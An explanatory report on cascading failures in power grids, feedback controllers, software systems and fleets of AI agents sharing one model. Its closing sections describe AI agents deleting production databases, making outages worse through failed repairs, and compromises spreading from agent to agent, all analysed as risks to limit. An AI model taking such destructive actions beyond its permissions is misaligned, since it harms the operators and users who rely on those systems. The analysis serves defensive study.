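In the sandpile model, grains of "load" land on random nodes. A node with $k$ links topples when it holds $k$ grains, and passes one to each neighbour, which may then topple too. Over time, a node becomes equally likely to hold any number of grains from 0 to $k-1$. One more grain therefore has a $1/k$ chance of toppling it and sending out $k$ grains. Each grain leads on average to $k \times 1/k = 1$ more, so the model settles at a branching ratio of 1. A small share of grains vanishes as they are passed on, which stops the load from building up forever.

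Researchers simulated two networks of 2,000 nodes, each with three links per node, and gave a varying share of nodes an extra link to the other network. As this share rose from 0.1% to about 7.5%, the probability of a cascade that overloaded more than half of one network fell by 70%. Most cascades are small, so the second network usually absorbed the load it received. Beyond 7.5%, large cascades became more common again because load returned more easily from the second network.

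The optimum holds for one network at a time. Large cascades across the whole system grew as links were added, mainly because each link raised the nodes' capacity and therefore the total load available to a cascade. This growth mostly disappeared when the team moved existing links across the boundary instead of adding new ones. Small cascades within each network also became more frequent with every added link.

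The owners of two networks may also disagree on the best number of links between them. When one network had three links per node and the other had four, the weaker, three-link network had the fewest large cascades with about 5% of nodes connected to the other network, while the stronger one had the fewest with about 30%. Grid companies couldn't simply aim for 7.5%, since the sandpile model ignores the physical laws that determine where electricity flows.

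### Tests with power flows

Electricity divides among all available paths according to how strongly each resists the flow, so losing one line can overload another far away and reduce the load on a neighbouring line. It doesn't take the shortest route, as load does in the Motter–Lai model, or shift only to neighbours.

In *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?* (2010), Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack compared measures based only on a grid's wiring with blackout sizes from a simulation of power flows. They simulated removing up to ten nodes from each of 40 areas of the eastern US grid and from a standard test network. Removing the ten busiest nodes blacked out 72% of demand on average, compared with 20% for ten random nodes and 5% for the ten least busy.

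Measures of the grid's wiring predicted the size of individual blackouts poorly. One such measure, connectivity loss, is the average share of generators that a node can no longer reach. Its correlation with blackout size was 0.477 over all simulations, and only 0.21 for random failures. Many disturbances that cut connectivity by less than 10% still caused very large blackouts. Attacking the nodes with the most links caused the greatest connectivity loss, but attacking the nodes carrying the most power caused the largest blackouts.

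Hines and colleagues ran the test because an earlier topological study had drawn attention from the US government and the press by concluding that attacks on lightly loaded nodes could cause disproportionately large failures. They found the opposite. Their benchmark was also a simulation, but its physics was closer to a real grid's.

### When communication helps the grid

Connecting a grid to a communication network also has a different effect when a model includes power flows and how the grid uses the communications. In *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014) paired a 2,383-node model of the Polish grid with a communication network that had nearly the same layout. They removed 5% of the nodes at random and varied the share of grid nodes with a communication link. In their "smart grid" models, a control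 centre uses these links to detect overloaded lines and quickly cut supply or demand to relieve them.

| Model | What happens in a communication failure | Effect of more links between the networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal smart grid | Does not occur, because batteries keep communications running | Less damage |
| Non-ideal smart grid | The control centre loses contact with part of the grid | Less damage |
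| Vulnerable smart grid | The generators and loads at that node stop at once | More damage |
| Topological model, without power flows | The connections of its partner fail at once | More damage |

In the non-ideal smart grid, power cuts can disable communication nodes, so failures do spread between the networks, but the benefit of being able to stop overloads outweighs this harm. Valdez and colleagues likewise report in their review that more coupling makes a grid more robust if power stations keep running without their control units, and less robust otherwise. A utility that adopts an AI controller faces the same choice, and can design its equipment to keep running safely when the controller stops responding.

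Korkali and colleagues also compared Watts's model with a power-flow model on five kinds of network. The networks ranked in nearly the same order in both, with lattices and the Polish grid among the weakest. But the Polish grid was much more fragile in the power-flow model than in Watts's, and it broke down more gradually as the initial damage grew. So simple models can help compare designs, but they are a poor basis for safety margins.

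### A few vulnerable lines

In the largest of these tests, *Small vulnerable sets determine large network cascades in power grids*, Yang, Nishikawa and Motter (2017) simulated the grid of the United States and southern Canada. They used 46 snapshots from 2008 to 2013, covering different seasons and levels of demand. In each run they removed three lines, recalculated the power flows, and let the remaining lines heat up, recalculating the flows whenever a line overheated and failed. They checked the cascade sizes against outage records from the Bonneville Power Administration, a utility in the Pacific Northwest.

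Only 10.8% of the lines ever failed directly in the simulations, and a fifth of those lines accounted for about 85% of the direct failures. Secondary failures, in which a line lost power because the lines feeding it had failed, were several times as common as direct ones. Far fewer lines were at real risk under a given set of conditions. In Texas, the average was 48 out of 7,637, or about 0.6%.

Cascades that cut off at least 300 megawatts tended to start near these vulnerable lines. Yang and colleagues compare this to Watts's model, in which large cascades tend to start next to nodes that a single failure can bring down. They suggest upgrading the lines that repeatedly fail from overload, but warn that this could shift the weak points elsewhere.

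Cascade size depended on conditions as well as location. The average cascade was 10 to 100 times as large in some snapshots as in others. This supports the idea that a mixture of good and bad days explains at least part of the heavy tail. It also means that a single safety study of a typical afternoon can miss most of the danger.

### Failures during the swing

Most of these models jump from one steady state to the next. When a line fails, they calculate where the flows will settle and check whether those flows overload any line. A real grid oscillates before settling because its generators are rotating machines with inertia.

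Schäfer, Witthaut and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamically induced cascading failures in supply networks*, include this motion through the swing equation,

$$I_i\frac{d^2\theta_i}{dt^2} = P_i - \gamma\frac{d\theta_i}{dt} + \sum_j K_{ij}\sin(\theta_j-\theta_i).$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the angle of machine $i$ relative to the grid's normal rotation, $I_i$ is its inertia, $P_i$ is the power it supplies or uses, and $\gamma$ is the damping. $K_{ij}$ is the strength of the line between two machines, and the line carries a flow of $K_{ij}\sin(\theta_j-\theta_i)$. After a fault, the angles move towards their new balance, overshoot it and swing back. If the flow on a line finally changes by $\Delta F$, its peak is about

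$$F^{\max} \approx F^{\text{old}} + 2\,\Delta F.$$

When one of the five parallel lines fails, each of the others settles at 125 but may first swing up to about 150. Lines with a capacity of 130 hold in the steady-state calculation but can overload during the swing. To avoid this, they would need nearly 50% spare capacity instead of 25%.

In a simulated grid of two generators and three consumers, the loss of one line would have left every other line within its limit once the flows settled. But another line overloaded about a second after the fault, while the flows were still swinging, and the whole grid then failed. The same study also simulated a grid with the layout of Spain's, with 98 nodes and 175 lines. When lines were set to disconnect at 52% of their theoretical maximum, an initial fault affected six lines on average, compared with one other line in the steady-state calculation. Most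 initial faults had little effect, but one disconnected 14 lines in seven seconds.

These results assume that a line disconnects the moment its flow exceeds the limit. In the simulation by Hines and colleagues, a line could carry an overload for some seconds, and in the model by Yang and colleagues, a line had to heat up before it disconnected. Such a line may survive a brief swing in flow, so how often these cascades happen depends on the settings of the protective relays, which disconnect equipment automatically.

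### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. The blackout affected more than 50 million people, some for as long as 16 hours, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. A panel of 49 experts investigated for ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators. The panel's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) identifies no single cause, but it describes a cascade in which generators disconnected because the voltage was too high, and each disconnection pushed it higher. Line-overload models leave out this kind of cascade.

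The mechanism involves reactive power, which flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. Equipment that supplies it raises the voltage nearby, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. A transmission line does both. With voltage $V$ and current $I$, it absorbs approximately

$$Q = XI^2 - BV^2,$$

where $X$ and $B$ are fixed properties of the line. When the current falls, the first term shrinks and the line absorbs less, or even becomes a net source. So taking load off the lines, which protects them from overload, can raise the voltage.

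Grid operators had spent the previous half hour damping oscillations in the power flow by cutting exports and reconnecting lines inside Spain. This reduced the oscillations but also raised the voltage. Then large renewable plants in Spain cut their output by about 500 megawatts in under a minute. Spanish rules required these plants to absorb reactive power in proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. Albustami and Taha (2025) calculate in *The Iberian Blackout* that this drop in output alone cut absorption by about 100 megavars (the unit of reactive power).

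| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 megawatts of generation disconnected near Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 megawatts disconnected near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 megawatts began to disconnect across several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnected |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France, a direct-current line, disconnected |

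The plants near Granada had been absorbing 165 megavars of reactive power, so losing them raised the voltage for the others, which is a reinforcing loop. Voltage control should have been the balancing loop, but it was weak or slow. Some conventional power stations absorbed less than they were supposed to. Staff had to switch on the shunt reactors, which also absorb reactive power, and only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32.

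Safety margins were also thin. Power Magazine explains that Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on a network where some generators only had to stay connected up to that same voltage, and some disconnected even earlier because their settings were wrong. Better relay settings would have interrupted the loop without new power lines.

Common remedies for overload would have done little good in the Iberian blackout, and some could have done harm. Extra capacity doesn't help when lines are lightly loaded, and switching in more lines adds reactive power, which raises voltage. In the smart-grid models of Korkali and colleagues, cutting demand stops the cascade. In Spain and Portugal, automatic systems cut demand as designed, but they responded to falling frequency and couldn't stop the voltage from rising. Losing demand also removes equipment that absorbs reactive power. More inertia wouldn't have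 kept the peninsula in step with Europe either, according to the final report, as quoted in *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) by UKERC, a British energy research centre. UKERC rejects the claim that too much renewable energy caused the collapse. Renewable plants could have helped control the voltage, but the rules didn't require them to, and the Spanish grid operator was still waiting for approval to change those rules.

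ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) calls the event the first of its kind. A later blackout in North Macedonia may be another example. Balkan Green Energy News reported in April 2026 that an ENTSO-E panel found that overvoltage caused that one too.

A threshold model can still describe such a cascade if it tracks the voltage at each plant's relay. In Albustami and Taha's model, a plant disconnects when that voltage stays above the relay's setting for too long. They tested it against detailed simulations, including one of a 2,000-node grid that reproduced the Iberian mechanism. The model flagged every event that caused a further disconnection within the relays' time window, and no plant it classified as safe then disconnected. It hasn't yet done this in a control room, where data on relay settings are often missing. Any response to a warning would also have to be fast. In the final 38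 seconds in Spain, manual control was too slow, and only equipment that adjusts the voltage automatically could have limited the rise.

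## How can automatic control turn a small disturbance into a large one?

Automatic control is a balancing loop that measures how far a quantity is from its target and pushes it back. But a push that is too strong or too late creates a new deviation, which can be larger than the first.

### Too many controllers

Suppose a power grid is 100 megawatts short, and a battery operator's software corrects half of any imbalance it measures. The shortage falls to 50, then 25, then 12.5. If five operators install the same software, each measures a shortage of 100 and supplies 50. Together they supply 250, leaving a surplus of 150. Each then corrects half of the surplus, which takes away 375 in total and leaves a shortage of 225.

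In general, if $N$ controllers each correct a share $g$ of the same deviation $x$, then

$$x_{t+1} = (1-Ng)\,x_t.$$

When $N$ controllers each correct a fraction $g$ of the same deviation, each step multiplies the deviation by $1-Ng$. The deviation shrinks only if $1-Ng$ is between −1 and 1, so $Ng$ must be between 0 and 2. With $g=0.5$, two controllers remove the deviation in one step. Three overshoot, but the deviation still shrinks toward zero. With four, a deviation of 1 swings between 1 and −1 forever. With five, it becomes −1.5, then 2.25, and after ten steps it is about 58 times its original size.

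Each of the five controllers works correctly and would halve the error if tested alone. They fail together because they act on the same measurement at the same moment. If they took turns, each measuring what the previous one had left, they would cut a shortage of 100 to about 3 in one round. Engineers could also divide each controller's correction by the number of controllers, but competing companies that buy the same product may not know how many others have it.

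### Delay

Delay makes a controller respond to a deviation that may no longer exist. If measurements are $k$ steps old when the controllers act on them, the rule becomes

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - Ng\,x_{t-k}.$$

Two controllers that each correct half of the measured deviation ($g=0.5$) remove it in one step if their measurements are current. With measurements one step old, the deviation goes 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0, 1 and repeats, because the controllers keep correcting after it has reached zero. With three such controllers, the deviation settles without the delay but swings more and more widely with it.

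For a constant delay, the deviation dies out only if $Ng$ is above 0 and below $2\sin\frac{\pi}{4k+2}$. If each controller corrects 10% of the deviation, the limits are as follows:

| Age of the measurement, in steps | Limit on $Ng$ | Most controllers that remain stable |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 19 |
| 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 6 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 1 |

In practice, the delay and the strength of the correction may vary over time. When they do, *New Stability Conditions for Linear Difference Equations using Bohl-Perron Type Theorems* (2009) proves that a stricter limit of 0.25 is enough for stability with delays of up to one step, and about 0.15 with delays of up to two.

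*Distributed delays stabilize negative feedback loops* (2009) also shows that a balancing loop is more stable when its parts have delays spread around an average than when every part has that average delay. In the example with two controllers, if one acts at once and the other acts two steps late, the average delay is still one step, but the swings now shrink by about 13% per step. Controllers that run the same software on the same data feed lose this benefit.

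In a system that already oscillates, such as a power grid, a delayed response can make a disturbance worse or help the system recover, depending partly on the length of the delay. Under a proposal called Decentral Smart Grid Control, the price of electricity rises when the grid's frequency drops, so customers use less power. *How Decentral Smart Grid Control limits non-Gaussian power grid frequency fluctuations* (2021) found that this response adds damping to the swing equation. But *Taming Instabilities in Power Grid Networks by Decentralized Control* (2015) found that a delayed response can amplify the oscillations. In a simulated grid of four machines, averaging the frequency over a second or two suppressed this amplification. With averaging, a delay of about four seconds made the grid recover from nearly every disturbance, but long delays always destabilised it.

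### Electricity demand that responds to price

Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter (2011), in *Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing*, studied a market that passes the wholesale price on to customers every few minutes. The grid operator knows what power costs to generate but not how customers will respond to the price, so it sets the price by assuming that demand in the next interval will equal demand in the last one. A low price makes customers use more, which raises the next price. Customers then use less, and the price falls again.

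Whether these swings die out depends on two elasticities. The elasticity of demand is the percentage by which demand falls when the price rises by 1%, and the elasticity of supply is the percentage by which supply rises. Suppose the elasticity of demand is 0.5 and the elasticity of supply is 1. A price that is 10% too high cuts demand by about 5%, so the next price is about 5% too low, and the one after that 2.5% too high. If the elasticity of demand is 1.5 instead, the errors grow from 10% to 15% to 22.5%.

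Roozbehani and colleagues proved that the price settles if $\theta$, the largest ratio of demand elasticity to supply elasticity at any price, is below 1. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and one of their example markets settles although its ratio reaches 2. They also proved that the average fluctuation in supply is at most

$$\frac{C}{1-\theta},$$

where $C$ depends only on the size of the random disturbances. The formula has the same form as the average size of a cascade, with $\theta$ in place of the branching ratio. At a $\theta$ of 0.9, the bound is five times as high as at 0.5.

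In one simulated day with five-minute prices, almost all demand responded to the price, and the market was 51 times as volatile as one in which customers ignored prices. Another simulated market, which kept 70% of its unresponsive demand, was only 2.3 times as volatile. A few responsive customers therefore do little harm. Better forecasts based on past demand helped little. Once $\theta$ exceeded 1.05, none of the forecasts tested could stabilise the market from every starting point.

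Electric cars could make far more demand respond to price. Hirth (2026), in *Smart Charging Without Rebound Peaks*, simulated 100 German households that share a transformer, 50 of which had a car that charged when power was cheapest. If all 50 cars charge at once at 11 kilowatts each, they draw 550 kilowatts, compared with a winter evening peak of 143 kilowatts for the households without them. With prices fixed in advance, the peak rose by 260%, even after an adjustment for the cars' extra consumption. When prices responded to the charging of similar cars across the country, it rose by only 5%, because charging made the cheapest hours more expensive and the cars spread their charging over more hours. Of the 38 earlier simulation studies that Hirth reviewed, 34 left out this balancing loop.

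The two studies differ mainly in when the price reflects demand's response to it. Hirth's model assumes that electricity retailers correctly anticipate how all the cars will react, although Hirth cites anecdotal evidence that today's retailers don't. In Roozbehani and colleagues' model, the operator learns of the reaction only afterwards. Linking demand to price can therefore smooth demand if the price adjusts in time, or make it oscillate if the price adjusts one step late.

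A national price also can't protect the grid in a neighbourhood with far more electric cars than the rest of the country. When Hirth assigned electric cars to only a quarter of local grids, peak demand in those grids rose by about three quarters, even with responsive prices.

AI could lead more homes to follow prices closely. *Agentic AI Home Energy Management System* (2025) describes a system in which a language model, rather than conventional software, schedules household appliances. In *LLMs for Agentic Home Energy Management*, Jonah, Moses and colleagues (2026) tested five language models on half-hourly prices over seven days. A perfect schedule would save more than a simple off-peak timer, and the models achieved 96.7–98.0% of that extra saving.

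If many homes used such agents with the same prices, the agents would tend to choose the same half-hours, and the schedules of better agents would match more closely, though this is conjecture. Jonah and colleagues recommend that separate software check whether each schedule is feasible before the appliances follow it. This check would catch an impossible schedule in one home, but it would miss a hundred feasible schedules that together overload a transformer.

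### Two stable states

The controllers above have one equilibrium, and the system either returns to it or swings away from it. Other systems have two stable states with a threshold between them. The road junction described earlier can clear 10 extra cars but locks up with 50. Crossing such a threshold is called tipping, and undoing the original push is often not enough to reverse it. This is hysteresis, which the superconducting grids also showed.

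*Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) describes this behaviour in computing, drawing on failures at Facebook. A metastable failure is an outage that continues after its trigger has gone, because a reinforcing loop sustains it. The engineer Marc Brooker welcomed the paper in a 2021 blog post but thought it overstated the idea's novelty, since control engineers and others already knew such problems well.

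The best-known loop of this kind is the retry storm. A program that gets no answer within a set time (the timeout) sends its request again. This works well when a message has been lost, but if the server is slow because it is overloaded, the retries add to the load.

In *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (2025), Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues simulated a server that could handle 10 requests a second and normally received 5. Programs waited five seconds for an answer and retried up to five times, and the queue held up to 150 requests. The load rose to 15 requests a second for ten minutes and then returned to 5. The server had still not recovered when the simulation ended 30 minutes later.

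A request that joins the server's full queue waits about 15 seconds, but the program that sent it stops waiting after five. The server still processes the request, although the answer is now useless. Meanwhile the program retries five times, so each request becomes six attempts.

| | Before the surge | After the surge |
|---|---|---|
| New requests per second | 5 | 5 |
| Attempts per request | 1 | up to 6 |
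| Attempts per second | 5 | up to 30 |
| Attempts the server can handle per second | 10 | 10 |
| Average time to an answer | about 0.2 seconds | about 15 seconds |

The outage continues after the surge ends because retries keep the server overloaded. If every attempt fails, the queue is sure to shrink only when new requests fall below about 1.7 a second, since six times that rate is about 10. By this count, at any load between 1.7 and 10 new requests a second, the same server can either work normally or stay overloaded, depending on its history.

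A smaller cut in load can be enough in practice, because an overloaded server may still answer some requests in time. In *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems*, Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues (2025) simulated another server with a capacity of 10, a load of 9.5 and up to three retries. It was still stuck ten minutes after a surge, but recovered quickly when they limited the load to 8.

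A shorter queue can also prevent the failure. When Isaacs and colleagues limited the queue to 35 requests, the longest wait was about 3.5 seconds, within the timeout, and the server recovered after the surge. The long queue had held requests until the answers were useless, so it did not provide the slack that loosens coupling. The team also reproduced the failure with a dummy service on real cloud infrastructure, where retries made up an even larger share of requests after the surge.

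### How common metastable failures are, and what sustains them

Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) searched hundreds of public incident reports and studied 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations for *Metastable Failures in the Wild*. They concluded that such failures caused at least 4 of 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services in a decade. Retries sustained more than half of the failures studied, and engineers reduced the load directly in more than 55%. The failures most commonly lasted 4 to 10 hours. The team relied on its own judgement where reports lacked detail. Companies mostly publish reports on serious outages, so the figures don't show what share of all failures are metastable.

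Companies often accept this risk because it saves money. Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can handle 300 requests a second. A cache, which stores copies of recent answers, can handle 90% of requests, so the company can serve 3,000 a second with the same database. If the cache fails, the database receives ten times the load it can handle. The database may then respond too slowly to refill the cache, so the overload continues.

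According to *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a small disturbance can grow into an outage when parts that would each be stabilising on their own form a loop. In one incident, an air conditioner failed and a processor overheated, so a thermal manager put the machine to sleep. A load balancer treated the sleeping machine as idle and sent it more work, which kept it hot.

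Another of their cases, from a large gaming platform, combined such a loop with a delay. A cluster manager replaced any server that stopped sending regular signals. After some servers crashed, the rest became too busy to send their signals, so the manager put them to sleep and woke others. Sleep commands took effect faster than wake-up commands, so the new servers started just as the old ones disappeared, and the new ones became overloaded too. The number of active servers kept oscillating even after the crashed machines had recovered. They redesigned the manager to wait for replacements to start before putting any server to sleep, and proved that this version always recovers once the crashes stop. For retry storms, they recommend handling new requests before retries, or making programs wait longer after each failed attempt.

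AI agents that repair cloud services are controllers too. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) predicts that companies will let agents respond to incidents first, and that the agents will fix many of them. In a complex enough incident, however, an agent's failed repairs could make the problem worse before anyone calls an engineer, who might then have to counteract the agent's actions as well as fix the original fault. The mechanism in this forecast resembles a retry storm, in which each failed attempt adds to the problem it was meant to solve.

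### When a model changes its own training data

A slower loop arises when people act on a model's predictions and the developer later retrains the model on data that their actions have changed. Perdomo and colleagues analysed this in *Performative Prediction* (2020). Let $\theta$ now stand for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and let $D(\theta)$ be the distribution of data that results when people use that model. The loss $\ell(z;\theta)$ measures the model's error on a data point $z$. Each retraining chooses the parameters with the lowest average loss on the data that the previous model produced:

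$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

To see when this settles, suppose the developer moves the parameters by a distance $\Delta$. The data then shift by at most $\varepsilon\Delta$, where $\varepsilon$ is the sensitivity of the data to the model. (The shift is the smallest average distance that data points must move to turn the old distribution into the new one.)

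That shift changes the slope of the loss by at most $\beta\varepsilon\Delta$. The smoothness $\beta$ limits how much the slope, taken with respect to the parameters, can change when a data point moves by one unit. Training looks for the parameters at which the average slope is zero. The strong convexity $\gamma$ is the minimum rate at which the slope increases as the parameters move away from that point. The best parameters therefore move by at most $\beta\varepsilon\Delta/\gamma$, and each change is at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ times the one before. Retraining converges to a single stable point if

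$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

*Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) gives an example in which $\beta$ and $\gamma$ both equal 1, and each retraining multiplies the prediction by $\varepsilon$. Suppose a model forecasts how far petrol demand will exceed normal, and drivers who see the forecast rush to fill up. If a forecast of 100 extra deliveries leads to 50 extra deliveries, later forecasts fall to 50, then 25. If it leads to 120, later forecasts rise to 120, then 144, and the data seem to confirm that demand is growing.

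As with responsive electricity customers, the effect is weaker if only some people react. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that if a constant share $\alpha$ of the data doesn't depend on the model, the multiplier falls to $(1-\alpha)\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. If half the data doesn't depend on the model, a multiplier of 1.5 becomes 0.75.

These results are proved, but only under strong assumptions. Perdomo and colleagues showed that without strong convexity, retraining can fail to converge even if $\varepsilon$ is tiny. The loss of a large neural network is generally not strongly convex in its parameters, so the theorem doesn't cover such models. Even when retraining converges, the stable point may not be close to the best possible model, as the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out. But this loop runs only as fast as the developer retrains the model,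 so people may have weeks to notice a problem.

### Warning signs

A system that is losing stability often recovers more slowly from small disturbances. Researchers call this critical slowing down. Suppose a deviation shrinks to a fraction $m$ of its size at each step, while small random shocks keep adding to it. The variance of the deviation is then $1/(1-m^2)$ times the variance of the shocks, and the correlation between one measurement and the next is $m$.

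| Multiplier, $m$ | Steps until a deviation falls below a tenth | Variance, relative to the shocks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 1.3 |
| 0.8 | 11 | 2.8 |
| 0.95 | 45 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 230 | 50 |

An operator could therefore watch for larger fluctuations and for successive measurements that become more alike. Alvaro and colleagues found a related pattern in their server models. Predicted recovery times rose rapidly as the settings approached those that allow metastable failure.

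But with too many identical controllers, $Ng$ approaches 2 and the multiplier approaches −1. Fluctuations still grow, but each measurement tends to be the opposite of the last, so the correlation falls instead of rising. A monitor that checks only for a rising correlation would not detect these growing fluctuations.

Some failures give no such warning. *Ruelle–Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems* (2026) explains that critical slowing down gives warning only if a gradual loss of stability causes the change and the measured quantity shows that loss. A large shock or a chance fluctuation can push a system over a threshold while it is still stable, and some systems tip because conditions change too fast. The server with a load of 5 recovers quickly from small disturbances until a surge disables it. Similarly, if a software update increases the number of identical controllers from three to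 five overnight, the system does not approach the limit gradually.

Even when stability declines gradually, the warning signs may come too late. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) shows that they may appear only very close to the tipping point, where a random fluctuation can tip the system before anyone has collected enough data. Shocks that are correlated over time can also cause false alarms because they can look like critical slowing down.

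Results from other fields suggest caution about relying on early warning signals. The review *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) finds that the classical indicators often fail to forecast reliably. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) reports that the signal was no practical help in anticipating the collapse of honey bee colonies. Engineers can test a server or a grid controller more directly by applying a large surge to a copy of the system and checking whether it recovers when the surge ends.

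## What changes when many parts run on the same AI model?

Five copies of one controller can destabilise a grid that a single copy would stabilise, because all five react to the same measurement at once. Operators who use the same AI model also share its errors, its updates and any weakness an attacker finds in it. If their AI agents exchange work and messages, a fault in one agent can spread to the others.

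In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) work out the mathematics of fleets, which are populations of AI agents that share a model, tools or an environment. They are economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and the Federal Reserve Board, but they write in their own names and call their August 2026 monograph preliminary. One of their examples is a fleet of software agents that can each change and deploy a company's code. A bad model update would degrade the judgement of every agent at once. Shared passwords could let a compromise spread from one agent to another.

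### One shock for every agent

To measure how bad things can get, Nagaraj and Lee use expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases, here the worst 5%.

Suppose each agent has a 1% chance of a failure that causes a loss of 100, so the average loss is 1 per agent. If all the agents run the same model and fail together, the worst 5% of outcomes consist of the 1% in which every agent loses 100 and another 4% in which no agent loses anything, for an average loss of 20 per agent. If the agents fail independently, the share of a large fleet that fails is nearly always close to 1%, so the average loss in the worst 5% of outcomes is only slightly above 1 per agent.

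| Agents in the fleet | Expected shortfall per agent if they fail independently | Expected shortfall per agent if they fail together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 100 | 3.4 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 | 20 |

In general, if a common shock has probability $p$ and costs each agent $M$, the expected shortfall over the worst $1-\tau$ of outcomes is

$$\frac{Mp}{1-\tau},$$

as long as $p$ is no larger than $1-\tau$. The size of the fleet doesn't appear in this formula. Nagaraj and Lee prove that when agents also have independent losses of their own, a large fleet's expected shortfall settles at this value plus the average of those losses. They call it a floor, because adding agents can't lower it. Halving the chance of the shock would.

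Real agents on one model don't fail in perfect unison, but they come fairly close. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) compared the errors that agents made on 50 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.68 between agents on the same model. With an error correlation of $\rho$, $N$ agents are worth

$$\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent forecasters. Ten such agents are worth about 1.4, and no number of them is worth more than 1.5. A market of ten agents was right 67.6% of the time, no better than the 70.2% of a single agent working alone.

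Some of that correlation would remain if the agents used different models, because some questions are hard for every model. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that how much excess agreement researchers find depends on how they define independence and which models and questions they include. Different models may also behave alike because developers train them on overlapping data, a risk that *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) raises for competing firms.

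Acting alike isn't always harmful. In a simulated market in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), prices stayed closer to an asset's true value as AI traders replaced traders who bought and sold at random. The AI traders acted alike, but they were right about which way the price should move. *Crowded at the Frontier* (2026) found that acting alike was harmful in a game that players win by choosing the option most others avoid. Volatility fell by 11% when one agent used a stronger model than the rest, but was 60% above its starting level when six did, because the stronger models tended to choose the same option.

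Each operator can have good reasons to pick the most popular model anyway. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces the formal study of this problem to Kleinberg and Raghavan. They showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can leave society worse off even when it looks best to every decision-maker, because its failures are correlated.

### Actions that nobody can undo

The floor matters most for irreversible actions, such as deleting a production database. In an example from Nagaraj and Lee, there is a 3% chance of a common shock that causes half of the exposed agents to take a catastrophic action, compared with 1% of agents at other times. If each action counts as a harm of 1, the expected shortfall is 0.30 per agent when every agent is exposed and 0.16 when only half are. A company can limit exposure by giving a model update to a few agents first. It can also remove the agents' permission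 to delete databases, which would lower the floor to the 1% that remains without a shock.

Faster detection doesn't change the result in this model because of the assumption that review happens only after an irreversible action. Requiring a person to approve a deletion beforehand counts as prevention.

Safeguards do help with reversible harm, but ones that are ample on most days can still fall short on the worst days. In another of the paper's examples, agents can do 0.3 units of harm in normal conditions and safeguards can contain 1.5. Under stress, the agents can do 2.2 units because they use more of their powers, and the safeguards can contain only 0.6 because reviewers are overloaded.

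### How far a compromise spreads

A common shock reaches every agent directly. Contagion starts with one compromised agent, and each of its links passes the compromise on with probability $q$. If agents have $c$ links on average, the branching ratio is

$$\beta = cq,$$

and a large outbreak reaches a share $S$ of the fleet, where

$$S = 1 - e^{-\beta S}.$$

This is the giant-component equation from percolation, with only the links that transmit counted.

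With four links per agent and a 40% chance of transmission, $\beta$ is 1.6 and a large outbreak reaches about 64% of the fleet. A compromise that starts at a randomly chosen agent also has a 64% chance of causing a large outbreak, and otherwise dies out after a few agents. If the chance of transmission is 20%, $\beta$ is 0.8 and outbreaks reach only a negligible share of a large fleet. Running different models can lower the chance of transmission this much, because an exploit written for one model often fails on another.

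Dividing the fleet into ten isolated segments caps an outbreak at about 6.4% of the fleet if every agent still has four links, all within its own segment. If engineers instead cut the links between segments without replacing them, each agent keeps only 0.4 links on average and $\beta$ drops to 0.16, so there is no large outbreak even within a segment. Two segments would then be enough, since they would bring $\beta$ down to 0.8. Nagaraj and Lee use the first assumption in their percolation model and the second in a later model of failures over time, but don't mention the difference. Which assumption fits depends on whether agents that lose partners in other segments find new ones in their own.

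The cap also applies only to an outbreak that starts in one place. An attacker who compromises agents in all ten segments can still reach 64% of the fleet.

Cutting links reduces agents' ability to check one another's work. Suppose each agent is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. For an agent to be right 90% of the time by following the majority of its peers, it needs nine of them. But with nine links per agent, the chance of transmission has to stay below 11% to keep $\beta$ under 1. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) combines these two requirements and shows that some kinds of network cannot meet both. A shared model makes them harder to meet, because nine peers with an error correlation of 0.68 provide only about as much checking as 1.4 independent ones.

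### Agents that respond to one another

A trading agent may sell because other agents are selling, even if nothing has gone wrong with its own model. Let $\lambda$ now stand for the share of its peers' average loss that an agent adds to its own. If the average loss would be $B$ without this response, the average with it, $A$, must satisfy $A = B + \lambda A$, so

$$A = \frac{B}{1-\lambda}.$$

At $\lambda = 0.5$, the average loss in the first example doubles from 1 to 2, and the floor from 20 to 40. At $\lambda = 0.9$, they rise to 10 and 200.

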